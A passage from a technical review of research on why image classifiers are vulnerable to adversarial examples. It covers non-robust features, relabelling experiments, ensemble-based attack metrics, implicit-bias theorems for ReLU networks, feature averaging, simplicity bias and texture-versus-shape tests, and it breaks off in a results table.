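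The multiplier comes from the exceptions, the inputs on which x₁ is wrong. To label those correctly, a classifier has to follow the weak numbers when they disagree with x₁. An attacker can take an ordinary input, on which x₁ is right, and shift its weak numbers so that it looks exactly like an exception. Ordinary inputs are 19 times as common as exceptions, so each percentage point of accuracy gained by labelling exceptions correctly can reduce accuracy under attack by up to 19 points. More training data doesn't help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

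If the reliable feature x₁ is always right (p = 1), the limit disappears, and a classifier that uses x₁ alone is perfectly accurate and robust. This is the main objection to assuming that the toy problem's limit also applies to photographs. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are well separated. If the classes as a whole are as well separated as those samples, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.

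Even when a classifier could be both accurate and robust, ordinary training may not find it. Ilyas and colleagues described a classification problem with well-separated classes in which many boundaries are perfectly accurate, but any standard loss leads to a fragile one. Only adversarial training finds the boundary that is also robust. Tsipras and colleagues argued that on real benchmarks, even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and will lose that accuracy when trained to ignore those patterns. They suggested that this may be why people, who ignore such patterns, score lower than models on certain benchmarks.

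Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how adversarial training changes the weight a classifier gives to a fragile feature. In their model, the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the best classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.03 and variance 0.0001, so their weights are 1 and 300. The classifier is 99.9% accurate, but a change of length 0.033 moves the centre of a class to the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin described boundaries tilted in the same way but attributed them to overfitting, whereas here the second direction does predict the label.

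Adversarial training with an L2 budget replaces Σ, in effect, with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, to take an illustrative value, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.10 and the weights 0.84 and 0.29. The centre of a class is now about 0.95 from the boundary, but clean accuracy has dropped to 84%. The added variance makes the narrow direction look unreliable to the classifier, so it gives up a good predictor for one that an attacker can't easily reverse.

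There is some evidence that real data behave like this. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier on MNIST digits gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to features whose correlation fell below a threshold. They also made a classifier robust without using adversarial examples, by training it only on the more strongly correlated features. Adding more weakly correlated ones raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

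### Training on images with the wrong labels

The strongest evidence for fragile patterns in photographs comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a wrong class and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to alter the image until the network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the altered images all seem mislabelled, such as an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

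When the wrong class was chosen at random for each image, the new network still labelled 63.3% of the real test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If the attacks had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

In a second version, the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". This is a harder test because the visible content now predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from an animal's shape would call new cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The network trained on these labels got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

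Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random version. An attack that pushes an image towards "deer" may add a faint trace of the features people use to recognise deer. Random labels don't counteract that trace, so a new network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled set, using ten features he could prove were robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images. Part of the 63.3% therefore probably comes from robust features. When trained on the shifted set, the same classifier got only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is much better evidence of fragile patterns.

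Another possible explanation is that the new network copies the old one. Every altered image has the label the old network gives it, so with enough images the new network might reconstruct the old one's behaviour, whatever the images contain. Eric Wallace's comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised this possibility, known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, the new network's good performance on real photographs means those features must predict the photographs' labels, as Ilyas and colleagues originally claimed.

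The experiment also implies a risk in collecting training data from strangers. An attacker can leave every label correct but imperceptibly alter each image towards the next class, which ties that class's fragile patterns to the wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that a network trained on such images should, by symmetry, give 43.7% of new photographs the label of the preceding class, for example labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

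### Attacks that match no pattern in the data

Nakkiran's main result was that an attacker can also fool a network without using fragile patterns. He trained one target network on CIFAR-10 and ten others of the same type from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a change that makes the target network f give the wrong label t while the other networks fᵢ keep giving the correct label y. It minimises

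L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The attack avoids changes that reverse a pattern all the networks use, because such changes would raise the second term. With a budget of 8/255, it still fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. Its images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on images made with ordinary PGD labelled 23.7% of real test images correctly. One trained on images made with his attack labelled only 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class in the list, the label paired with their visible content in training. This also counts against the distillation explanation. The target network gave nearly all of the images made with his attack their new labels, so a new network had as much opportunity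 to copy it as before, but it learned nothing about the correct labels.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from faint pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values running from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse the network's classification of almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but lost that robustness as it memorised the mislabelled images. Tanay and Griffin had seen the same effect in linear classifiers trained on images of pure noise.

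He also objected to the formal definitions. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same value on all real data, for instance by adding a term that is zero on real images and large very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, so we learn nothing about the data from their existence. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition admits such artificial cases, but argued that their experiments, which support a stronger claim than the theory does, rule them out. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless added term, they said, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on real ones.

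Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted Nakkiran's findings and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features of the data. They claimed that some do, so repairing the faults of individual networks won't be enough. That is much easier to defend than the title of their paper, and the experiments with shifted labels support it well. The claim leaves open how much each weakness contributes.

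### Are these patterns useful for anything else?

If a fragile pattern carries real information about an image, we might expect other ways of learning from images to benefit from it too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, where a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, where it learns to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They trained networks by each method on images meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features, extracted from networks trained with labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on normal images.

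On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79.1% of normal accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features worked well for training with labels, but fell to 30.7% under the worst of the other methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like a meaningless patch that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class.

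The robust features are a good control, because they also came from networks trained with labels and worked with every method. But the conclusion relies on a strict definition of "real", which requires a feature to help every method. A pattern that predicts the labels of unseen photographs is a regularity in the labelled data, even if it doesn't help a network fill in missing patches. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and these didn't carry over to other methods either. Each training method seems to find its own fragile patterns, so the data alone can't determine which ones a network will use.

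### Sorting attacks with an ensemble

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attacks rely on each weakness. They use the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot of one particular network without adding or removing predictive patterns in the data. They first repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on relabelled images reached 62.0% clean accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When the attacks were designed not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing gives. The basic finding holds up, but accuracy with shifted labels ranges from 23.7% to 43.7% across the three groups, which used different attacks.

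Their metric uses an ensemble, which here means four more networks with the same architecture and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They average the four networks' probabilities for the original image and again for the altered image. The difference between the two lists is their Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure that is zero when the lists are identical. Since some classes are easier to tell apart than others, they divide by the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved:

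score = JS(ensemble on original, ensemble on altered) / (average JS between the two classes).

A score of 1 means the change affected the ensemble as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the other class would. A score near 0 means the change fooled the attacked network but hardly affected the others, so it counts as a bug.

Crawford and colleagues count the share of attacks that score below 0.10, which is a strict cut-off. Suppose there are two classes and the ensemble is normally 95% confident in the correct label. An attack that lowers this confidence to 90% scores about 0.10. One that lowers it to 60% scores about 0.44, even though the ensemble still gives the correct answer. An attack that scores above 0.10 has therefore affected the other networks but hasn't necessarily fooled them.

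Crawford and colleagues checked the metric against a second sign of a real feature. Networks train on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, so the patterns they learn should survive those changes. When the researchers made the same changes to images produced with ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of the images built not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This confirms that the two extremes differ in kind. It doesn't show that an attack with a score of 0.3, say, mixes the two in that proportion, and the researchers say that attacks probably lie on a continuum.

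For an ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The decline was slower on SVHN, where 10.3% still scored below 0.10 at 8/255.

These percentages exclude images on which the attack failed, which are common at small budgets. The CIFAR-10 network had 94.1% clean accuracy and 66.5% robust accuracy at 1/255, so the attack turned correct predictions into wrong ones on about 28 images in every 100, of which roughly 18 were bugs. At 3/255, robust accuracy was 3.7%, and the attack succeeded on about 90 images in every 100. Roughly 36 of those were bugs, twice as many as at 1/255 but a smaller share of the total.

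Bugs still exist at larger budgets, despite the drop to 0.2%. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran found bugs for nearly every image at that budget by searching for them. PGD stops finding them because it lowers the loss for the attacker's label as far as the budget allows, and at larger budgets the best way to do that is to add the patterns that networks associate with that label. The metric therefore measures how a particular attack uses its budget rather than what makes the network vulnerable.

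Adversarial training protects against both weaknesses. At an attack budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy, and 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. That share fell to 3.5% only when the budget was raised to 32/255.

### Bugs and sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues also looked at how the loss for the attacker's label changes around an altered image. The loss is low at the altered image itself. If the attack uses a predictive pattern, the loss stays low when the image shifts a little in random directions, much as it does around a normal photograph. If the attack uses a bug, the loss rises steeply in every direction. The network then gives the wrong answer only in a very small region (a sharp minimum), so cropping or recolouring the image usually restores the correct label.

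If sharpness is the cause, training that discourages it should remove bugs and leave fragile patterns in place. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(θ + v, x, y) ].

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has the same form as adversarial training, but the worst-case change v applies to the network's parameters instead of the image, and r limits the size of that change. Earlier researchers noticed that SAM makes networks slightly more robust, and suggested that it leads them to learn more robust features.

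The results of Crawford and colleagues point to bugs instead. With SAM, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of attacks below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. To see whether the features had also become more robust, they measured the smallest change that affected the patterns used by the whole ensemble. This change averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) both with and without SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarially trained networks.

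So SAM removed many bugs but had no effect on the fragile patterns, which is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. The network's robust accuracy at 5/255 was still only 0.7%. The evidence that sharpness causes bugs is less direct. SAM smooths the loss with respect to the parameters, but the sharp minima around bugs appear when the image changes. Crawford and colleagues didn't show how smoothing the loss with respect to the parameters also smooths it with respect to the image.

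### Can a dataset make a network robust?

If fragile patterns in the data were the main problem, a network trained on images without them should be robust even without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building what they called a robust dataset. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image x, recorded g(x), the outputs of the network's last layer before the final scores. They then picked another training image at random, altered it over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until it produced outputs close to g(x), and gave it the label of x. Because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, only the features the robust network responds to should predict it.

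An ordinary network trained on these images had 85.4% clean accuracy on real photographs. Its robust accuracy was 48.2% at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 21.9% at 0.5. At the same budgets, robust accuracy was 4.5% and 0% for a network trained normally on the original images, and 82.5% and 70.9% for the adversarially trained network. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. A network trained on that dataset had 87.7% clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

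Changing only the data clearly helped, which supports their view that the data matter. But most of the gap to adversarial training remained, and it widens under stronger attacks. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack at 4/255 in the L-infinity norm to test networks trained on robust datasets. They reported robust accuracy as low as 2.2% for training with labels and 0.23% for contrastive learning. Crawford and colleagues, using PGD, measured 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 21.9% of Ilyas and colleagues, who used a much tighter L2 budget.

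Li and colleagues took the shortfall to mean that networks have weaknesses that don't come from the data. Bugs would be the obvious candidate, since removing fragile patterns from a dataset doesn't prevent them, but fragile features had evidently come back in the network trained on robust images. When Crawford and colleagues applied their metric at 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on that network scored below 0.10, and most of the attacks had changed patterns that similar networks also used.

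To check, they used this network to build another dataset by the same recipe. The resulting images looked more like the random images they started from, as images extracted from an ordinary network do. Images extracted from an adversarially trained network, by contrast, visibly resemble the class in their new label. This comparison was made by eye, but it agrees with the metric.

Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones. The adversarially trained network may recognise a dog's outline by combining many small patterns so that no small change to the image can reverse the total. An image that produces the right total also contains the small patterns, and a new network with ordinary training can use them separately, because the dataset determines only which label each image has, not how a network computes it. This weakens the original argument considerably,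 since removing fragile patterns from the data gives some protection against very small changes but very little against changes of the size that researchers normally use.

### How much of the vulnerability comes from the data

On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of successful PGD attacks on an ordinary network at 1/255 exploit errors specific to that network, but almost none do at 8/255, the usual budget. At 8/255, either these errors or bias in the data is enough by itself to bring robust accuracy close to zero. Nakkiran's attacks avoid shared patterns and still succeed 98.6% of the time, and SAM removes many network-specific errors without making the network usefully robust. Because the effects of the two weaknesses overlap, the vulnerability can't be divided between them, and it would be wrong to attribute 99.8% of it to bias in the data.

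The metric also relies on networks with different random starting weights learning the same features. If the attacked network has learned a real pattern that the other four missed, the metric will count an attack on that pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues warn that this may happen on tasks where results vary a lot between training runs. On their own data, I worry more about the opposite mistake. All five networks share one architecture and one training procedure, so they could also share a flaw that corresponds to nothing in the photographs, and the metric would attribute that flaw to the data.

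The relabelling experiments are better evidence on this point, because a new network would not learn to label unaltered photographs correctly from a shared blind spot. They show that the photographs contain fragile patterns that predict their labels. Networks trained on shifted labels reached 33.4% or 43.7% accuracy by learning from those patterns when everything visible pointed to the wrong class, but these figures don't show how much a normally trained network depends on them.

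## Does training prefer fragile solutions over robust ones?

In several simplified problems, ordinary training ends in a fragile solution even though a robust one fits the data equally well. Mathematicians have proved this for small networks on idealised data. The classes in these problems are far apart and the network is large enough to represent a robust solution, so the fragility cannot come from overlapping classes or too little capacity. Researchers do not yet know whether the same tendency explains why large image classifiers are fragile.

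### How training chooses among solutions that fit

A modern network usually has more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters label every example correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys research on which of these settings gradient descent reaches.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x, trained on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). This loss is always above zero, so even when every example is on the correct side, training can lower it further by making w longer. As w grows, the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. If two examples have scores y w·x of 1 and 2, the first has about 2.5 times the loss of the second. If w becomes ten times longer, the scores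 become 10 and 20, and the first has about 22,000 times the loss. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the first example, and w turns so that the boundary moves away from it.

In the long run, w points in the direction that solves

min ‖w‖² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example.

The distance from x to the boundary is y w·x / ‖w‖. The shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1 therefore puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, and that distance is the margin. So for a linear classifier, gradient descent is implicitly biased towards the solution that best resists L2 changes to the training data. But it approaches that solution very slowly. The gap remaining after T steps is proportional to 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

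A two-layer ReLU network computes

N(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + …,

where each term is one neuron, which is active only when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is above zero. Doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four and leaves every label unchanged, so again only the direction of θ, the full list of parameters, matters. Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, proved that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes the loss small enough, the direction of θ approaches a stationary point of

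min ½‖θ‖² subject to y N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a problem without constraints, these conditions require the gradient to be zero. A stationary point is not necessarily even a local optimum.

This resembles the linear problem, where ‖w‖ is also the rate at which the classifier's score changes with the input, so a small norm means robustness. But for a network, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights and biases, and the output can still change quickly with the input when the parameters are small.

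### A robust network that training doesn't find

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which small parameters and robustness conflict. Each of the d training examples has d input values. Example i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half of the examples have the label +1 and the rest have −1. The network has one neuron for each example. It adds the outputs of the neurons for positive examples and subtracts the outputs of the neurons for negative ones.

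In a robust version of this network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. On its own example it outputs 2 − 1 = 1. On every other example its input is −1, so it is inactive, and only a change of length at least √d/2 can activate it. A smaller change can affect only the one active neuron, which isn't enough to reverse the label.

Halving the weights and removing the biases gives a version that the margin criterion prefers, because each neuron still outputs 1 on its own example and the parameters are smaller. But each neuron's input is now exactly 0 on every other example, so any increase activates it. An attacker can flip a positive example by adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 positions that belong to negative examples. Each negative neuron then outputs only 4/d, but together they output 2, and the score falls from 1 to −1. This change has a length of 2√2, or about 2.8, however large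 d is. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the robust version withstands any change shorter than 27.7.

The example only compares two networks. To show that training ends in a fragile one, Vardi and colleagues proved a theorem about every stationary point of the margin problem. It assumes m training examples of length √d, with at least a fixed share of each label, and requires that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

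where p is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different examples. Under these conditions there is a single vector, proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, that reverses the network's answer on every training example. The attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length is of the order of √(d/m), whereas a robust network with one neuron per example would require a change of the order of √d. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss.

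The proof relies on the fact that at a stationary point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Moving an input along a vector built from all the examples therefore shifts the inputs to many neurons at once. For a positive example, this attack doesn't raise the output of any neuron that counts towards +1, and it raises the total output of those that count towards −1 by at least 2. Every training example has a score of exactly 1 or −1, so this reverses the label.

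The theorem's main weakness is its limit on the number of examples. With 3,072 input dimensions, it covers about 1,000 examples if they are exactly orthogonal, but fewer than ten if they are random points, because random points overlap slightly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they overlap much more. A second version of the theorem covers a dataset of any size if the condition holds for the examples that lie exactly on the margin, but it is hard to know in advance whether it will hold.

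In experiments, the effect held well beyond the conditions the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to roughly 31,600 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. A single change much shorter than √d reversed the network's classification of every example on or near the margin, and these made up at least 92% of each dataset. Networks with 100 neurons and with 8,000 were about equally fragile. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in practice.

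### Good generalisation and fragility together

Because the theorem covers only training examples, it doesn't show whether a network that has learned something useful would also be fragile. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, using data that form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is a centre plus random noise, and all examples in a cluster share a label. A training set of about k ln²(d) examples is enough to include every cluster.

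Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every network at a stationary point of the margin problem labels nearly all new examples correctly, even if it has many more parameters than training examples. They also proved that a single change to the input, of length on the order of √(d/k), reverses the label of nearly all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand changes of length up to √d/8. The implicit bias that prevents harmful overfitting therefore also makes the network fragile.

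The data don't make this outcome inevitable. If the noise is small, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also right on nearly all new examples, but an attacker needs a change of the order of √d to fool it, far larger than the change that fools the trained network.

The theorem needs clusters that are very far apart relative to the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per input value, the constants in the proof require about 1.4 million input values for even two clusters to qualify. With much weaker noise, of standard deviation 1/√d, a problem with 3,072 inputs can have nine clusters. Constants in such proofs are often much worse than necessary, so the effect may also occur in cases the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks. In his survey, Vardi wrote that researchers did not yet understand the implicit bias of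 designs such as ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier with shortcut connections between layers.

### Why averaging makes a classifier fragile

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that gradient descent on such clusters makes each neuron's weights point towards the average of all the cluster centres with one label. A robust network would instead have a separate neuron for each cluster.

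To see why averaging is fragile, take k orthogonal cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ, each of length L. The averaging network gives an input x the score

max(0, sum of μⱼ·x over positive clusters) − max(0, sum of μⱼ·x over negative clusters).

An input at a positive centre scores L², because its inner product with every other centre is zero. The attacker moves it away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones at once. This direction is the sum of the negative centres minus the sum of the positive ones, a vector of length L√k, so a step of length ε lowers the score by εL√k. The label changes once ε exceeds L/√k.

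Two orthogonal centres of length L are √2 · L apart, so a classifier with boundaries halfway between clusters would withstand changes of up to about 0.71L. With 50 clusters, the averaging classifier fails at 0.14L, making it about five times as fragile. With two clusters, the two classifiers are equally fragile. The data would need 5,000 clusters for averaging alone to make a classifier fifty times as fragile.

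Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent gets very close to this averaging solution in a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems describe only where training ends up in the limit. Their proof needs stricter assumptions: the centres are exactly orthogonal, the starting weights are very small, training adjusts only the first layer, and the number of inputs grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. They said these assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with ten clusters and 1,000 examples, the neurons still learned averages with only 3,072 inputs, far fewer than k¹⁰.

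They then looked for averaging in a network trained on photographs, a ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network and trained only that part. In one version, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, and the neurons for each group aligned about equally with the average internal representation of each of its five classes. With the original ten labels, each set of neurons aligned with a single class. This supports the theory for the last layers of a network, where the classes already form clusters. It doesn't show that averaging happens in the earlier layers, which work on pixels.

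### What finer labels change

If averaging arises because the labels don't distinguish the clusters, then training with cluster labels should help, and Li, Pan and colleagues proved that it does. They trained a similar network to identify the cluster, then summed the cluster probabilities to get a positive or negative answer. Each neuron aligned with one cluster centre, and the resulting classifier withstood changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

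Fragile networks can also predict more detailed labels, so these labels don't force a network to be robust. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a fragile network in which each neuron responds mostly to its own cluster but also to every other cluster with the same positive or negative label. It identifies nearly every cluster correctly and is as fragile as the averaging network. With detailed labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to a robust solution instead.

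They tested this on whole networks trained from scratch. The tasks were to separate odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks with a range of L2 budgets, networks trained with all ten labels were more robust on these two-way tasks than networks trained with two. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier already uses ten labels, and the one Salvatore and colleagues examined had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. If averaging also explains that result, the relevant clusters must be finer than the classes, perhaps separate poses or body parts. Li, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition systems considerably more robust.

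### When implicit bias favours robustness

Changing the network's activation function can also turn the implicit bias towards robust solutions, without any extra labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied the same kind of data, with K orthogonal cluster centres of length 1 grouped into two classes. They replaced each neuron's output max(0, w·x) with

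max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights, so the neuron responds much less unless the two point in nearly the same direction.

This affects how neurons turn early in training, when their weights are still small. An ordinary positive neuron, with p = 1, turns towards every positive cluster that activates it, and each of those clusters pulls equally hard. If the cosines between the neuron and two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3, it settles between them. With p = 3, the strengths of the two pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, so the nearer centre pulls four times as hard. This ratio grows as the neuron turns towards the nearer centre, and the neuron ends up aligned with that centre alone.

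Min and Vidal proved that the averaging classifier fails at a change of length about 1/√K, while a classifier with separate neurons for each cluster and p of at least 2 withstands changes of up to nearly √2/2, or about 0.71. These are the values calculated above with L = 1. They conjectured, but did not prove, that training reaches the robust classifier when p is at least 3 and the noise and starting weights are small enough. They supported this with a proof about the early stage of training on noiseless data. In a simulation with ten clusters, networks with p = 3 learned every centre and were much more robust than networks with p = 1, which learned only the two averages. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the p = 1 half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting.

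On real data, small networks also became more robust to PGD-type attacks as p increased, and their clean accuracy rose slightly. Min and Vidal trained them to separate odd from even MNIST digits and, separately, to sort photographs from 256 classes into ten arbitrary groups, using features from a frozen ResNet. The explanation fits these results less well than it fits the simulation, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. The networks were also more robust on ordinary digit recognition, where each class has its own label.

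Implicit bias can therefore lead to fragile or robust solutions. The proofs of fragility apply to ReLU networks trained with coarse labels on many well-separated clusters. For the same clusters, theory or experiment suggests that training finds a robust solution if the labels identify the clusters, or if the neurons respond mainly to inputs close to their own direction.

### Relying on the simplest pattern

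In the cluster problems, each example contains only one informative pattern, its cluster centre. Photographs usually contain several. A classifier separating white swans from bears could use colour or shape. A linear rule can capture colour, but it fails on polar bears. Shape is more reliable but requires a more complex rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets containing both simple and complex patterns to find out which kind a network learns.

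"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a pattern's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. Each example in the paper's main dataset consists of 50 numbers. The first number is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so one cut separates the classes. For each of the other 49 numbers, the classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly. A classifier that combined all of them would be robust, because an attacker would have to change many at once.

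The trained networks used only the first number, the simple one. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing some of an example's numbers with values drawn at random, regardless of the label. Replacing the simple number reduced the network's ability to rank positive examples above negative ones to chance, while replacing all 49 complex numbers had no effect on it. The same happened with 249 complex patterns and one simple one. When they removed the simple pattern from the data, networks of the same kind learned the complex patterns and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the network's size nor the amount of data had prevented the earlier networks from learning them.

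A similar experiment used images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, where a zero was always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

Shah and colleagues also computed a single change that fools a network on many inputs at once. It could alter any part of the input, but it mostly altered the simple pattern. In the 50-number dataset, 99.6% of the L2 budget went into that pattern, and in the pictures 99.3% went into the digit. The bias toward simple patterns can also reduce ordinary accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the simple pattern so that it could predict only 95% of labels, networks still relied on it and got about 95% of test examples right, although the complex patterns would have given them 100%.

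This is compatible with feature averaging, where a network combines every pattern it can, because in both cases training ends with a nearly linear boundary. When each example contains a single cluster centre, such a boundary has to combine all the centres. When each example contains one simple pattern and many complex ones, it can use only the simple one. In both cases, training does not find a more complicated boundary that would lie further from the data.

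These datasets were designed to make simplicity measurable, and natural photographs don't divide as neatly into simple and complex patterns. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and it offers a rigorous treatment for networks with one hidden layer. Simple patterns also aren't necessarily fragile, since people can easily see the digit in the combined pictures. The harm comes from relying on the digit alone, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the same thing happens in natural images.

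### Texture, shape and shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, like colour for the polar bear. Surface patterns are likely shortcuts in photographs. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Jo and Bengio, who found that convolutional networks depend so heavily on the surface statistics of images that filtering the training set drastically reduced test accuracy.

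The best-known claim of this kind is that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. For an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9% probability, and neither of its next two guesses was a cat. Networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly used shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the architecture alone did not determine the preference.

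*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identified three faults in this test. The added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

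Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

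| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
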